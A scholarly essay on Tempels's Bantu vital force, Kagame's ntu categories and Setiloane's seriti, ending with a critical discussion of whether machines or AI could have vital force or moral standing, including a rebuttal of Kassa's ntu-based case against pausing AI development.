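# Bantu vital force and the moral standing of artificial beings

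## Vital force in Tempels's Bantu Philosophy

Vital force is the usual English name for an idea that several twentieth-century writers attributed to Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa. On this view, to be is to be a force, and God, the dead, the living, animals, plants and minerals all have force but differ in rank. If even a stone has force, a made thing such as an artificial intelligence might have it too. This raises the question of whether having force would give it moral standing. A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something.

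"Bantu" names a family of several hundred related languages of central, eastern and southern Africa, and by extension the people who speak them. These people have never formed one nation or followed one religion, which matters for much of the criticism of the claim that they have an ontology of their own. Ontology is the part of philosophy concerned with what being is and what all existing things have in common. The claim became famous mostly through a short book by a Belgian missionary, Placide Tempels.

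### The missionary and his readers

Tempels was born in Berlaar in 1906, joined the Franciscans in 1924 and went to Katanga, in the south of the Belgian Congo, in 1933. He learned Kiluba, Kibemba and Swahili and spent twenty-nine years among the Baluba and the Babemba, as Müller recounts in *Placide Tempels' 'Bantu Philosophy'* (2025), a study of the book's publication and reception. Draft chapters of *Bantu Philosophy* appeared in Flemish in Congolese journals. Antoine Rubbens, a lawyer, translated them into French, and the Lovania press in Elisabethville published the result in 1945. A revised Dutch edition followed in Antwerp in 1946. By then the book had opponents in the Church, including Jean-Félix de Hemptinne, the apostolic vicar of Katanga, who read it as a frontal attack on missionary methods and accused Tempels of helping Bantu nationalism. Tempels had to return to Belgium in 1946,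 and his superiors did not let him go back to the Congo until 1950.

English-speaking philosophers mostly know the work through Colin King's translation, Tempels's *Bantu Philosophy* (1959). King translated from the French, then consulted the Dutch and included additions from Tempels. Tempels wrote for missionaries, magistrates and administrators, "all who wish to civilize, educate and raise the Bantu". He told them that their teaching failed because they had never studied what their converts already believed.

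Tempels inferred his thesis from a whole people's conduct. He argued that it could not stay so uniform for so long without an underlying logical system of ideas, so he looked for the idea that kept recurring. People greeted one another with "you are strong", asked God and the ancestors for force, and said that they were "dead" of hunger or fatigue. A *bwanga*, or magical remedy, did not have to touch the wound, because its purpose was to strengthen the whole person. In 1936 Tempels set his student teachers at Lukonzolwa an essay on the obstacles to conversion. To his astonishment, they all wrote that people believed they would die if they abandoned the customs of their ancestors, and none of them listed practices.

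### Being as force

Tempels holds that for the Bantu, force is what a being is. "Force is the nature of being, force is being, being is force", he writes. He considers the formula "being is that which has force" too weak, since it still treats force as something a being has, as did the philosophy he says he learned as a seminarian. On his account, the Bantu see forces with different natures where Europeans see beings with different natures. He qualifies this by saying that the Bantu speak and act *as if* beings were forces, and that they hardly ever use the general concept. He also holds that each being is a force of its own, and rejects the view of ethnographers who wrote of *mana* that a single energy runs through everything.

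If being is force, a being can become more or less of what it is. Europeans think that a person can learn and mature, but that human nature itself doesn't change. Tempels takes the words "I am becoming stronger" to mean growth in being itself, and he compares this with the Catholic teaching that grace strengthens the soul. A man who becomes chief changes in this way, and takes a new name because he is no longer what he was. Illness, injustice and failure diminish a person's being. The Baluba may even say that a man who behaves unworthily is not a *muntu*, which Tempels defines as a vital force with intelligence and will and prefers to translate as "person".

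A being's force can grow or shrink, but only God can give existence (*kupanga* in Kiluba) or take it away. A stronger force can paralyse a weaker one until it does nothing, yet the weaker force still exists. Tempels places some of the dead in this state, describing an ancestor who can no longer reach the living as "completely dead", with his energy at zero. If being simply is force, it is hard to see what remains of a being whose force is nil, and Tempels does not address this difficulty.

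Tempels also holds that, in Bantu thought, forces depend on one another and no created being exists independently of the rest. A child remains a force under the forces of its father and mother for life, in a bond that resembles the one between creature and Creator. He likens the world to a spider's web, in which no thread can move without shaking the others. Scholastic philosophy, the medieval tradition in which the Church trained its priests, instead treats a created being as a substance, which exists in itself and not in something else. In that view, a child, once born, is a complete human being whose existence no longer depends on its parents.

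In Tempels's account, God ranks highest, having force in himself and increasing it in others. The founders of the clans, to whom God first passed his force, come next, followed by the other dead in order of birth. The living rank after the dead, and among them too the elder outranks the younger. The eldest of a clan links the ancestors to their descendants and strengthens everything that lives on the clan's land. Tempels uses this to explain the protests he heard when the colonial government appointed a chief of the wrong rank. People told him that nothing would grow and that the women would bear no children. Animals, plants and minerals rank lowest. Each class has its own internal order, so a chief can show his rank among people by wearing the skin of an animal that is royal among animals.

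Influence travels through this hierarchy according to three laws:

1. A person, living or dead, can directly strengthen or diminish the being of another person.
2. Human force can directly influence the being of an animal, a plant or a mineral.
3. A rational being can act on another rational being indirectly, by passing its influence to an animal, plant or mineral, which then affects the target.

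Tempels adds that the indirect influence always takes effect unless the target is stronger, gets help from a third party, or protects himself with lower forces stronger than his enemy's.

### Stones, tools and European skill

Tempels writes that all beings in the universe have vital force of their own, "human, animal, vegetable, or inanimate". A few pages later he defines *bintu*, the Kiluba word for things, as forces without reason and "not living". These statements are hard to reconcile. The term "vital force" implies life, and one of his correspondents, a nun at Bunia, reported that for the people there life and force were the same, so it is unclear what the vital force of a nonliving thing would be.

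Translation may be part of the trouble. King notes that the Dutch text uses two words, *kracht* and *sterkte*, both alone and joined to the word for life, and that the French translates all of these as *force*. Tempels also hints at another answer when he prefers to speak of influences on life rather than on being, because he holds that lower forces exist to serve human life. A stone's force would then be vital because it can strengthen a living person. This is an inference from his remarks, though, and it does not explain why the force should belong to the stone itself. Patrick Aleke later objected to attributing vital force to inanimate things at all.

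Tempels claims that animals, plants and minerals exist, by God's will, only to increase the vital force of people on earth. Some ethnographers had reported that stones and trees influenced whoever came near. Tempels answers that he never met an African who would accept this, and that the theory of forces rules it out because a lower force never acts on a higher one by its own initiative. If a rock or a waterfall seems to do so, he holds, then God, a spirit or one of the dead is acting through it. This answer relies partly on his own testimony and partly on deduction from the system he is trying to establish, so it is unclear what report could ever have counted against him.

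Several of his examples concern things that people make, own or use:

- A remedy contains a *kijimba*, the part of a being in which its force concentrates, such as a lion's tooth. The kijimba is the active element, and a remedy can "grow cold" and stop working.
- Medicinal herbs act only through the vital force of a strong living person, who has to "stir up the roots".
- A possession shares in its owner's influence, and damage to it diminishes the owner.
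- Basket-making may involve no such agency at all. Traps and weapons are different, since they pit the maker's force against that of another living being, and smiths believe that they cannot turn ore into metal without calling on a higher force.

In every one of these cases the power comes from a living being or passes through one. Tempels credits no tool with starting anything.

The same holds for European machines. Tempels writes that the white man's technical skill made him look like a master of great natural forces, so the Bantu had to place him in the hierarchy as an elder, a human force greater than that of any African. Their own remedies had no effect on him. The high rank belongs to the man, not his equipment; Tempels remarks elsewhere that learning to drive a car brings nobody closer to wisdom. He was writing as a missionary in a colony that Europeans ruled by force, and this account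 of why Africans looked up to them was convenient. Some of his own evidence fits it less well. He reports that after the revolts of 1944, Congolese with a European education in Elisabethville claimed to have found the "magic" way to the force of the Whites, and announced that Blacks and Whites would now change places. These men evidently did not think the ranking was fixed by nature.

### Objections and replies

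Edmond Boelaert, a fellow missionary in the Belgian Congo, was the first serious critic of Tempels's work. He reviewed it in *The Bantu Philosophy According to Placid Tempels* (1946) and again in *The "Bantu Philosophy" according to E.P. Tempels* (1947). He denied the contrast Tempels drew between Bantu and European thought, since Europeans also wish each other health and strength, and scholastic philosophy also teaches that to be is to act. Boelaert further argued that Tempels had confused a thing with the concept of it. Aquinas held that goodness and being are the same in the object, but that the mind grasps being first. Similarly, every being may be a force without the concept of force replacing the concept of being. He wrote that to claim otherwise was to give the Bantu a completely different mind.

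He questioned the lower forces most strongly. If a force is a principle of activity, he asked, what does it mean to call plants and stones forces when they cannot act? And if all influence passes from one inner nature to another, why does anyone need food, knives or a roof?

Tempels answered in a private letter of July 1947, which the English edition of the 1946 review reprints. He complained that Boelaert inferred what Africans must think from Thomism (the philosophy of Aquinas), a method that would leave ethnology nothing to discover. This is a fair point about method, but it doesn't answer the question about plants and stones. Tempels's book is more helpful on that question. In a hunter's remedy, a lion's tooth adds the lion's power to kill, even though a person has to put it to work, so a lower force can have its own character without any initiative. Tempels also accepts physical causes.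 He grants that a microscope may show how a man died, and argues only that his relatives would still want to know the cause behind it. Boelaert also complained that Tempels had not cited a single argument by a Bantu philosopher, and this objection is harder to answer.

Two decades later that complaint became a dispute over the word "philosophy". In *Conceptual Take-Off Conditions for a Bantu Philosophy*, a lecture given in Léopoldville to an audience largely of Congolese students, Crahay (1965) defined philosophy as explicit, critical reflection on experience. He argued that a vision of the world is the language *of* experience, whereas philosophy is a language *on* experience, and that philosophy cannot be implicit. The vision Tempels had recorded was coherent and original, and it included a morality and a religion, but nobody in the book questions it or compares it with another view.

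Tempels had already published a partial reply. He presents his study as "no more than an hypothesis" and admits that the systematic form is his own work. He also argues that a philosophy is critical if it rests on observation and deduction, even when it turns out to be false, which makes the standard much easier to meet. Crahay's distinction undermines the title *Bantu Philosophy* but little else in the book, since people can believe that everything is a force whether or not anyone has argued for it.

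In *On 'African Philosophy'*, the Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji (1983) makes a deeper objection. He calls Tempels's book "ethnophilosophy" because it presents a people's customs, proverbs and institutions as a philosophy that all of them share without knowing it. Readers who doubt Tempels's interpretation have no original text to check it against, as readers of Hegel do. The Rwandan priest Alexis Kagame, who worked from grammar, also believed in a collective Bantu philosophy but rejected the equation of being with force, and the evidence gives an outsider no way to decide between him and Tempels. Tempels's book also treats Africans only as its topic, never as participants in the discussion.

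Hountondji combines this with the political criticism of the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire, who argued that talk of Bantu ontology drew attention away from wages, housing and food. Both men focused on the passage that places Europeans above all Africans. Whatever he intended, Tempels, a missionary, helped the colonial order by presenting it as part of the metaphysics of the colonised.

The best answer to Hountondji comes from people who treat the hypothesis as open to correction by further work. The Dutch philosopher Angela Roothaan reviews some of them in *Colonial heritage or philosophical source?* (2024), on the Blog of the APA. She points out that Tempels had teachers. A Black fellow priest, whom the English version reduces to "a Bantu", explained *muntu* to him, and according to a recent Congolese volume, a woman named Maman Lenge taught him Luba wisdom. In the same volume, Patrick Monga-Kasimba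 returns to Luba language and customs and confirms that vital energy is central to them and that, on this view, reality consists of relations. But he rejects the hierarchy as the basic pattern, because the relations also run in circles and in both directions, and he places God inside the living whole, not above it.

The thesis can therefore be checked, at least in part, and some parts hold up better than others. The evidence is thin and conflicting. Müller notes that the linguist Ernst Dammann, in an afterword to the 1956 German edition, found no obvious trace in the Bantu languages of a striving to strengthen life. Monga-Kasimba extends his conclusions from the Baluba to ancient Egypt and to African thought in general, which repeats the habit that Hountondji attacked.

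Roothaan wants to keep the relational core of Tempels's account. In *From Intrinsic Value to Ontological Reality* (2026), she argues that it can ground the intrinsic value of nonhuman beings. Müller doubts that Tempels thought of vital force as relational at all, but his image of the web and his statement that a human being outside the interaction of forces has no existence in Bantu thought suggest that he did. The main obstacle for Roothaan is Tempels's claim that lower beings exist only to strengthen people. Anyone who uses his account to argue that a river or a forest matters for its own sake has to reject that claim, and probably the hierarchy of beings too.

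The South African philosopher Bernard Matolino sees a deeper problem and accuses Tempels of philosophical racialism. He argues that Tempels set out to refute Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, the French theorist of a "primitive mentality", but ended up sharing his assumption that Africans think in a fundamentally different and inferior way. In Matolino's reading, Tempels presents Bantu categories as mystical and inarticulate, so European readers must set aside their own logic to follow them. Much in the book supports this charge, including Tempels's declaration that Europeans will be the ones to tell the Bantu "in precise terms, what their inmost concept of being is".

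Müller replies that Tempels was ahead of his time in treating Africans as rational, and Tempels did write that whoever denies a people any system of thought excludes them from humanity. Some of the offence also comes from the translators. Roothaan cites earlier studies which found the French and English versions more racist and colonial in tone than the Dutch. In one sentence that Müller compares, Tempels wrote that Europeans, and not the Blacks, should learn to think more philosophically. In King's version, Europeans should master African thought before they "set about teaching these Africans" European thought. But Müller also cites a passage from the Dutch edition of 1946 that ranks white men above Africans, and that edition uses the word "primitive" as well.

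## Kagame on ntu and Setiloane on seriti

Tempels inferred his ontology from how people behaved, whereas Alexis Kagame looked for one in how they spoke. Kagame (1912–1981) was a Rwandan Catholic priest, poet, linguist and philosopher from a lineage of court historians. The colonial authorities found his writings of the late 1940s too political and pressed his diocese to send him to Rome, where he took a doctorate in philosophy, as Martinon recounts in *Alexis Kagame*, an annotated bibliography. His thesis appeared in 1956 as *La philosophie bantu-rwandaise de l'être*, a dialogue on the concept of being in one language, Kinyarwanda. In *La philosophie bantu comparée* (1976) he extended the inquiry to about 180 languages and dialects.

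### Four words from one root

Bantu languages sort their nouns into classes, much as French does with masculine and feminine, but they have many more classes. Linguists usually count sixteen main ones in Kinyarwanda. A prefix marks a noun's class and usually changes between singular and plural.

The root *-ntu* cannot stand alone. With the prefix for people it becomes *umuntu*, "person", and the plural of that word gave the language family its name. Other prefixes turn the same root into words for a thing, a place and a manner. Kagame (1970), in *The Bantu Concept of Space-Time*, a paper for UNESCO, writes that the root means "Being" but needs a prefix to give it a definite sense. He takes the four words as the names of four categories that cover everything that exists. Writers on Bantu thought generally drop the first vowel:

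| Kinyarwanda word | Usual short form | Everyday meaning | Kagame's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| *umuntu* | muntu | person | being with intelligence |
| *ikintu* | kintu | thing | being without intelligence |
| *ahantu* | hantu | place | being that locates in space and time |
| *ukuntu* | kuntu | way, manner | the manner in which something is |

The English words "someone", "something", "somewhere" and "somehow" work in a similar way.

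Kagame takes the four words for his categories from the grammar, but he sorts things into them by what they are, not by the noun class of the words for them. A cow is a kintu, for example, even though the Kinyarwanda word for it, *inka*, has no *ki-* prefix. The grammar does not fix the number of categories at four either, because the root takes other prefixes too. The best-known example is *ubuntu*, "humanity" or "generosity", which is not one of his categories.

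The 1970 paper deals mainly with hantu. The same word can locate a thing or mark a duration, but Kagame denies that this shows any confusion between space and time. He argues that many movements can happen in one place, so a speaker must give both a place and a time to single one out. Kuntu covers whatever exists only as a way in which something else is. Ukwamedua's *A Critical Review of Alexis Kagame's Four Categories of African Philosophy* (2011) gives beauty and laughter as examples.

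God falls under none of the four categories. Everything in them has come into existence, whereas Kagame describes God as a "Pre-Being" that never had to begin. Smith's *God Gone Astray*, an essay on the 1976 book, explains that Kagame considers it heresy, from the Bantu point of view, to call God a supreme being, because this would make God one more thing that had come to exist.

### Being or force?

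According to many summaries, Kagame, like Tempels, took all beings to be forces. Ukwamedua writes that for Kagame everything in the four categories "must be conceived not as a physical substance but as force". Kanu, in *A Review of "La Philosophie Bantu Rwandaise ae L'Etre" by Alexis Kagame*, describes ntu as a universal force that shows itself in all four.

In his own paper, Kagame writes that *-ntu* means being and never calls it a force. Smith's summary of the 1976 book gives the root's meanings as "being", "existent" and "something". Hountondji, who had no wish to defend Kagame, read him the same way.

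The other reading probably comes from Janheinz Jahn, a German writer whose book *Muntu* (1958) combined Kagame's categories with Tempels's forces. Ukwamedua relies on Jahn at many points, and this shows in his account of Kagame's Rwandan ontology, which includes the term Nommo from the Dogon of Mali, the orishas of the Yoruba, and the Bon Dieu of Haitian religion. He also places God outside ntu on one page, which is Kagame's view, and inside muntu on another, which fits Tempels, who called God the great Muntu.

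Kagame thinks that everything is in motion. Each existent, "animated or not", moves from its beginning towards its completion. Nobody can observe this motion directly, and people notice only afterwards that they have aged. But the motion is a passage through time, and unlike in Tempels, a being does not gain or lose strength by it.

Kagame also leaves God out of his classification, whereas Tempels put God at the top of the ranking of forces. Tempels built his book on a contrast between European and Bantu ideas of being, but according to the Kenyan philosopher D. A. Masolo, whom Kanu cites, Kagame saw no significant difference between the Greek concept and the Bantu one.

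### The line between muntu and kintu

Intelligence separates the first two categories, which Kagame calls "reasoned" and "unreasoned" being in the 1970 paper. In Ukwamedua's account, people can reflect, compare and invent, while animals live mainly by sensation. People and animals share a principle of life, which he calls the shadow, but only people have the principle of intelligence.

Kagame therefore classes a being as muntu because it has intelligence, not because it is alive. A cow is alive but is a kintu, while he counts the dead as muntu because their intelligence survives. On this analysis, *umuzimu*, the Kinyarwanda word for the spirit of a dead person, means a being that has intelligence without life.

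Everything else without intelligence is a kintu, including what people make. Ukwamedua lists plants, animals, minerals, tools and "object[s] of customary usage", and Kanu also includes tools. A bow or a necklace would belong here with a stone or a goat, since Kagame's definition does not distinguish things that grew from things people made. Ukwamedua and Kanu add that a kintu has no will of its own and stays inert until a muntu sets it to work. This probably comes more from Jahn than from Kagame, who writes that movements take place even in inanimate objects.

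### Aristotle in Kinyarwanda

Aristotle listed ten categories: substance, quantity, quality, relation, place, time, position, possession, action and passion (being acted upon). Kagame's four categories cover exactly these ten. As Crahay pointed out, kuntu covers seven of them. Hantu combines place and time, and muntu and kintu divide substance between them. Rwandan grammar alone is unlikely to have produced this match. The Congolese philosopher Elungu charged, in Martinon's summary, that Kagame had simply laid Aristotle's truths over mismatched pieces of Rwandan society and history.

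Crahay also thought that Kagame inferred too much from sayings and images. Kinyarwanda speakers talk of the borders of the world, where palisades of reeds hold up the sky, and Kagame derived from this the principle that whatever has a surface must have a limit. The 1970 paper has a similar case, a Rwandan tale in which a man owes Death a calf and Death demands one that is neither male nor female. The man's son advises him to agree, provided that Death collects it at a moment that is neither night nor day. Kagame finds in this the doctrine that there is no middle between being and its opposite, though a listener might equally take it as a story about how to avoid repaying a debt.

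Smith has a related worry about Kagame's account of God. Kagame's "Pre-Existent", which is beyond being but causes all beings, closely resembles the God of certain Greek Christians of late antiquity who were influenced by Plato. Kagame was a Catholic priest, and Smith suspects that he read his existing beliefs into the language.

In Kagame's defence, he did not hide the borrowing. Crahay reports that Kagame called the Aristotelian concepts his instruments and sometimes noted where Kinyarwanda differed from them. Crahay accepted such instruments in principle, since Aquinas had used Aristotle and Aristotle had used Plato, but he complained that Kagame never criticised either the instruments or the worldview he found with them. Martinon goes further and denies that Kagame misapplied Aristotle at all, holding that he worked from linguistic patterns "irrespective of Western traditions", but this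 is hard to accept given the match with Aristotle's ten categories.

A better defence is that the language does not always fit the European model. Kagame observes that in Bantu languages the verb "to be" needs something after it, such as a quality or a place. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" would only prompt the question "you are what? where?" To say that someone exists, a Kinyarwanda speaker has to say the person is *there*. One form, *liho*, applies only to the living, while *baho* can also refer to the dead and the unborn. Any speaker can check these claims, and none of them comes from Aristotle. The division of substance by intelligence isn't one of Aristotle's ten categories either, and the two Kinyarwanda words do support Kagame here.

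People don't necessarily think in the categories of their grammar. French speakers, for example, don't believe that tables are female. Lawyer, O'Gara and colleagues, who studied how people categorise Kinyarwanda nouns in *Meaning or morphology*, note that it is unknown how far the noun classes influence speakers' mental groupings. Bassey and Mendie (2019), in *Alexis Kagame's Ontological Categories*, avoid the problem by treating philosophy as an individual's interpretation of a culture's symbols. On that view, Kagame's system is legitimate philosophy, but it is his own interpretation and not evidence of what Bantu speakers in general believe.

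### Out of the hole in the ground

Gabriel Setiloane, a South African Methodist minister and theologian, thought missionaries had brought his people, the Sotho-Tswana, a poorer idea of God than the one they already had. His thinking began from a myth. *Creation as a Dwelling Place of God*, a master's dissertation in theology (Kaunda, 2010), reconstructs his view from works published between 1975 and 1998, and most of what follows is Kaunda's reading.

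In the story, the first men came out of a hole in the ground with their women, children, cattle, goats and dogs. Loowe, a one-legged agent of Modimo (God), led them out and then went back. The rock was still soft, so their footprints remain in it, and Loowe's is the only one that points towards the hole. People across southern and central Africa know of such holes.

Setiloane notes that the story has no moment of creation, because people and animals had always lived below ground with Modimo. It has no first individual either, since people arrive together, along with animals. The trees, grass, mountains and rivers were already on the surface, and people believe that they will still be there when humans and animals have gone. Setiloane thinks this is why the Sotho-Tswana valued them so highly. Kaunda adds that the story does not rank men above women.

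Setiloane also argues from grammar, though on a smaller scale than Kagame. *Modimo* belongs to a noun class that includes smoke, fire, wind and mist, which people cannot take hold of. He concludes that the Sotho-Tswana never thought of Modimo as a person, and he refers to Modimo as "IT". He describes Modimo as the source of everything and a force that runs through all things, living or not, however lowly. Setiloane calls this panentheism, the view that God is in everything and also more than everything.

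For Setiloane, a human being resembles "a magnet, creating with other creatures a complex field". When one moves, the magnetisation of all the others changes, for good or ill. He therefore rejects the idea that the individual is closed and self-sufficient. The energy in the field comes from Modimo and flows through everything, but it is stronger in human beings. He even uses the saying *Motho ke Modimo*, "a human being is divine". Masoga's *A critical dialogue with Gabriel Molehe Setiloane*, which draws on interviews and unpublished papers, explains that this means sharing in divinity without claiming to equal it.

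The Sotho-Tswana word for a person's life force is *seriti*, which translators usually render as "dignity" or "personality". Masoga describes it as a magnetic energy that comes from Modimo and joins each person to other entities, "which may be human or not". Because it comes from Modimo, it outlasts the body, so the dead live on as ancestors. Kaunda reports that Setiloane found seriti in animals, trees, hills, lakes, mountains and the rest of creation, each giving off force like electrons in a live wire.

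All of these examples are natural. Kaunda's chapter on Setiloane mentions "objects" and inanimate things in general, but it never discusses a tool, a house or a machine. A force that inhabits everything should also inhabit a hoe, but this is an inference, not a claim Kaunda attributes to Setiloane. In the Sotho-Tswana story, nobody carries a tool out of the hole. In a Chewa story from Malawi that Kaunda places alongside it, the first people leave footprints in soft ground, and so do a hoe, a winnowing basket and a mortar leave their imprints. Tools are present from the start in the Chewa story, but it never describes them as having any force.

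Setiloane's account draws on Tempels, so it doesn't independently confirm him. Setiloane took the phrase *force vitale* from Tempels and the idea of "vital participation" from Vincent Mulago, a Congolese priest who had developed Tempels's work. He also quoted the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle on force being everywhere, and thought atomic physics supported this view because it had released energy from inanimate matter. But the energy in its atoms doesn't make a hill sacred. The myth itself includes people, animals and a one-legged guide, but not energy, which Setiloane added.

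### What speakers mean by seriti

Ordinary usage gives Setiloane limited support. Rathete (2007), in *The Reality and Relevance of Seriti in the Past and Present*, a doctoral thesis on the Northern Sotho of South Africa, distinguishes three kinds of seriti. One consists of kindness, generosity, hospitality, wisdom and good public speaking. Ancestors confer another on people who perform the proper rituals. People build up the third with strong medicine to harm others or gain an unfair advantage.

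Rathete concludes that the kind of seriti based on good conduct is becoming more common, while the harmful kind is fading and people are giving up parts of the ancestral kind, such as consulting traditional healers. He expects that ordinary people asked about seriti today would mention generosity or speaking well in a tribal court, and would not connect it with ancestors. He attributes the change partly to Western culture and to churches that condemn ancestral rites.

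Rathete agrees that seriti once had a stronger metaphysical sense, so this doesn't show that Setiloane was wrong about the past. Rathete's view that every person, even a thief, has seriti simply by being human is more of a problem, because it ties seriti to people and gives no reason to look for it in lakes. He also says that people could strengthen their seriti to hurt their neighbours. If so, it is hard to accept Kaunda's claim that the life force is by its very existence directed towards good relationships.

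### One energy or many forces

Tempels and Setiloane share a vocabulary but disagree about what exists. Tempels rejected the idea of a universal force and described many separate forces, while Setiloane described one energy in everything. Ba (2016), in *L'«être» à l'épreuve de la diversité dans la philosophie comparée*, reads Tempels as holding that everything in some way takes part in the whole. That reading makes Tempels sound like Setiloane, but Tempels's forces depend on one another without merging.

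The three accounts describe a stone differently. For Tempels, it is a separate force of low rank. Kagame would class it as a being without intelligence, a classification that doesn't require it to have any force. In Setiloane's account, it holds some of the same energy that flows more strongly through a person. Kaunda complicates Setiloane's view by adding that forces differ in essence, even though they all come from one source. He does not explain how this fits with the idea that they differ only in strength.

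Setiloane, Tempels and Kagame also disagree about what sets people apart. Setiloane thinks that people became aware of themselves, their community and God as they came out of the hole, but the animals and hills have seriti without any such awareness. For Tempels, both reason and rank by birth matter. Only Kagame makes intelligence the whole test. By his definition, a thing that gained intelligence would no longer be a kintu, however little force it had.

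## Could a made thing or an AI hold vital force?

Neither Tempels nor Kagame wrote about thinking machines, and only a handful of later authors have connected such machines with vital force or ntu. The longest discussion is in *Ancient Wisdom, African Philosophy, and Future Technology* by Kassa (2025), a theologian at Villanova University, who argues from ntu that nobody should halt the development of AI. Ogonegbu and Ogelenya (2025), in *Consciousness and the Question of Self*, understand consciousness as vital force and discuss machines in one paragraph. Kaunda (2021), in *Spirit Name (Ishina Lya Mupashi) and Strong Artificial Intelligence (Strong AI)*, starts from the spirit name, an idea of the Bemba of Zambia, and asks whether an AI could be a person in Bemba thought. A 2020 discussion paper by Sabelo Mhlambi, summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, applies ntu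 to AI governance, but Mhlambi uses the word for a process of becoming a person.

Scholars mostly discuss vital force and artificial intelligence separately, even within the same book. *Conversations on African Philosophy of Mind, Consciousness and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has one part on mind and another on technology. According to a contents list, Ada Agada's chapter on vital force is in the first part, and no chapter title in the second part mentions the idea. In *Artificial intelligence and African conceptions of personhood*, which the same volume reprints, Wareham (2021) argues, without relying on vital force, that an AI could be a person because of its capacity for relationships. Studies of machines in terms of *ase*, the Yoruba name for a comparable power, are even harder to find. Readers therefore have to infer most of what the accounts of vital force imply for a car or a chatbot.

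### A low force in human hands

The simplest argument that a machine could hold vital force rests on Tempels's view that to be is to be a force. On that view, a machine is a force because it exists, and its metal and silicon place it with the minerals at the bottom of the hierarchy. A low-ranking force can still be powerful. Tempels calls the crocodile formidable and locates its murderous force in its watchful eye, yet it ranks below every human being, and a fisherman can borrow its power. By the same reasoning, a machine could outdo people at many things and remain a force at their disposal.

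This answer does not depend on any claim about machine minds. Its weakness is that Tempels did not rank beings by their material alone. He defined a muntu as a force with intelligence and will, so a machine that had both would meet that definition whatever it was made of.

His account of Europeans in the Congo raises a similar difficulty. Their technical skill supposedly earned them a high rank, so someone who judged a capable AI by its skill might rank it above its owners. The comparison is imperfect because the Europeans were already human. Still, a low rank looks secure only for machines without intelligence or will.

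### Force without life

Patrick Aleke's *Being and Force* (2021) gives the clearest reason to think that a made thing or an AI could not hold vital force. Aleke thinks that Tempels confused *existential force* with *vital force*. Existential force, which he also calls ontological force, belongs to anything that actually exists. Vital force belongs only to living things and is a perfection added to their existence, as feeling is in sentient beings and reasoning is in rational ones. A rock therefore has existential force but no vital force. The philosopher Martin Nkemnkia holds that everything that exists lives a life of its own, which Aleke calls a contradiction in terms unless someone explains what it means.

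Aleke reaches this conclusion by considering three meanings of "being is force". It could mean that being and force are identical, that force is the essence of being, or that force is an attribute of being, and he defends the last. He regards force as what medieval philosophers called a transcendental property, one that belongs to every real thing, as unity and goodness do. Things become apparent and affect one another through force, so nothing that exists is completely inert.

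Aleke does not discuss machines, but his distinction is easy to apply to them. An AI system has existential force because it exists and acts on people and other machines, but it has no vital force because it is not alive. Better performance would not change this, because a machine can become more skilled without coming to life.

Aleke's linguistic evidence is weaker than his distinction. He lists African languages that have one word for "thing" and another for "force", such as *oyong* and *kuyeng* in Korring, a Nigerian language, and takes this as a sign that speakers do not equate the two. But English speakers have separate terms for heat and the motion of molecules, which are the same thing. Aleke would need evidence that speakers refuse to call a stone a force, which a list of words cannot provide. His distinction still works as a proposal about how to use the terms, and it avoids the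 odd result that nonliving things have vital force.

A harder problem is that he counts life, feeling and reason as different perfections. People have both life and reason, but an AI might turn out to reason without living. Saying that it had no vital force would then be true, but would leave out the most important fact about it, that it reasons. Existential force is also important in his account, because all beings have it and can therefore relate to one another as a community. A machine would belong to that community without being alive.

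### Kassa's intelligent kintu

Kassa begins with the fear that AI will escape human control, and with the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments. He thinks that both rest on a picture of technology as an object outside humanity. People have depended on tools since they first used sharp stones, and tools depend on people. He therefore places technology inside a single interdependent whole, together with God, humanity and the cosmos. He develops this idea from ancient Egyptian creation texts and then from ntu, which he describes as a "vital force, element, or being" that runs through everything. The argument from ntu goes roughly like this:

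1. Technology is kintu. Kagame's own examples of the category include bows and necklaces.
2. Kagame defined kintu as being without intelligence, which fitted the technology of his day.
3. With AI, kintu has become intelligent.
4. Kintu, muntu, hantu and kuntu depend on one another, so stopping any of them, "even momentarily", would rupture the whole.
5. An intelligent kintu can know that it belongs together with humanity, so nobody needs to fear that it will destroy humanity.

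At its best, this is an argument against treating AI as an alien intruder. If people and things share ntu, then intelligence in a thing is another way ntu unfolds, and people should try to live with it and guide it.

The first step is a fair reading of Kagame, but the third conflicts with his definition of kintu. Kagame defines kintu, in a French phrase that Kassa quotes, as *l'Etre-sans-intelligence*, "the Being without intelligence". On that definition, an intelligent kintu is a contradiction in terms. A thing that acquired intelligence would become a muntu, and it would not have to be alive to be one, since the dead are also muntu.

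Kassa expects that Kagame would have no difficulty revising the category today. But if kintu no longer means a being without intelligence, it needs another definition. Defining it as "made by people" would exclude the hens, trees and stones that Kagame also lists. Defining it as "not human" would keep them, but would replace Kagame's division by intelligence with a division by species.

Kassa also suggests that Africans traditionally saw all things as intelligent, because intelligent spirits inhabit them, and that Kagame compromised on this to win acceptance from European academics. He offers no evidence for either claim. If things were always intelligent, AI has changed nothing, and the third step is false for a different reason. Moreover, a spirit living in a rock does not make the rock itself intelligent. Tempels, for example, attributed whatever such a rock did to the spirit.

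The fourth step confuses a category with its members. Kagame's categories may well need one another, since people could not exist without things and places, but a pause in training large AI models would still leave the world full of things. Hens and trees are also kintu, and people kill hens and fell trees without any rupture in being. Kassa quotes the philosopher D. A. Masolo, who describes kintu as forces that act only "under the command of a force with intelligence". If Masolo is right, a person who switches off a machine is doing what a muntu normally does with a kintu. If the AI has become a muntu, switching it off might wrong it, but Kassa does not make that argument.

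Everything shares in ntu, including a crop and the locusts that eat it, so sharing in it gives no reason to expect harmony. In Tempels's version, intelligent beings can be dangerous. He reports that a person may have a "life giving will" or a "destroying will", and that hatred or envy can by itself reduce the force of someone weaker. The Baluba call this influence *bufwisi*. An AI that became a muntu might have either kind of will. If all beings are connected like the threads of a web, harm can spread among them as easily as help.

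Kassa concludes that there is no reason to worry, but his own view of modern life weakens that conclusion. He holds that people belong together with the rest of reality and that modern society has forgotten this. If humans can forget it, a machine presumably can too. Two points he concedes are also good reasons for concern: AI systems may copy the exploitative habits of the people who build them, and technology can gain a momentum that overrides its makers' intentions.

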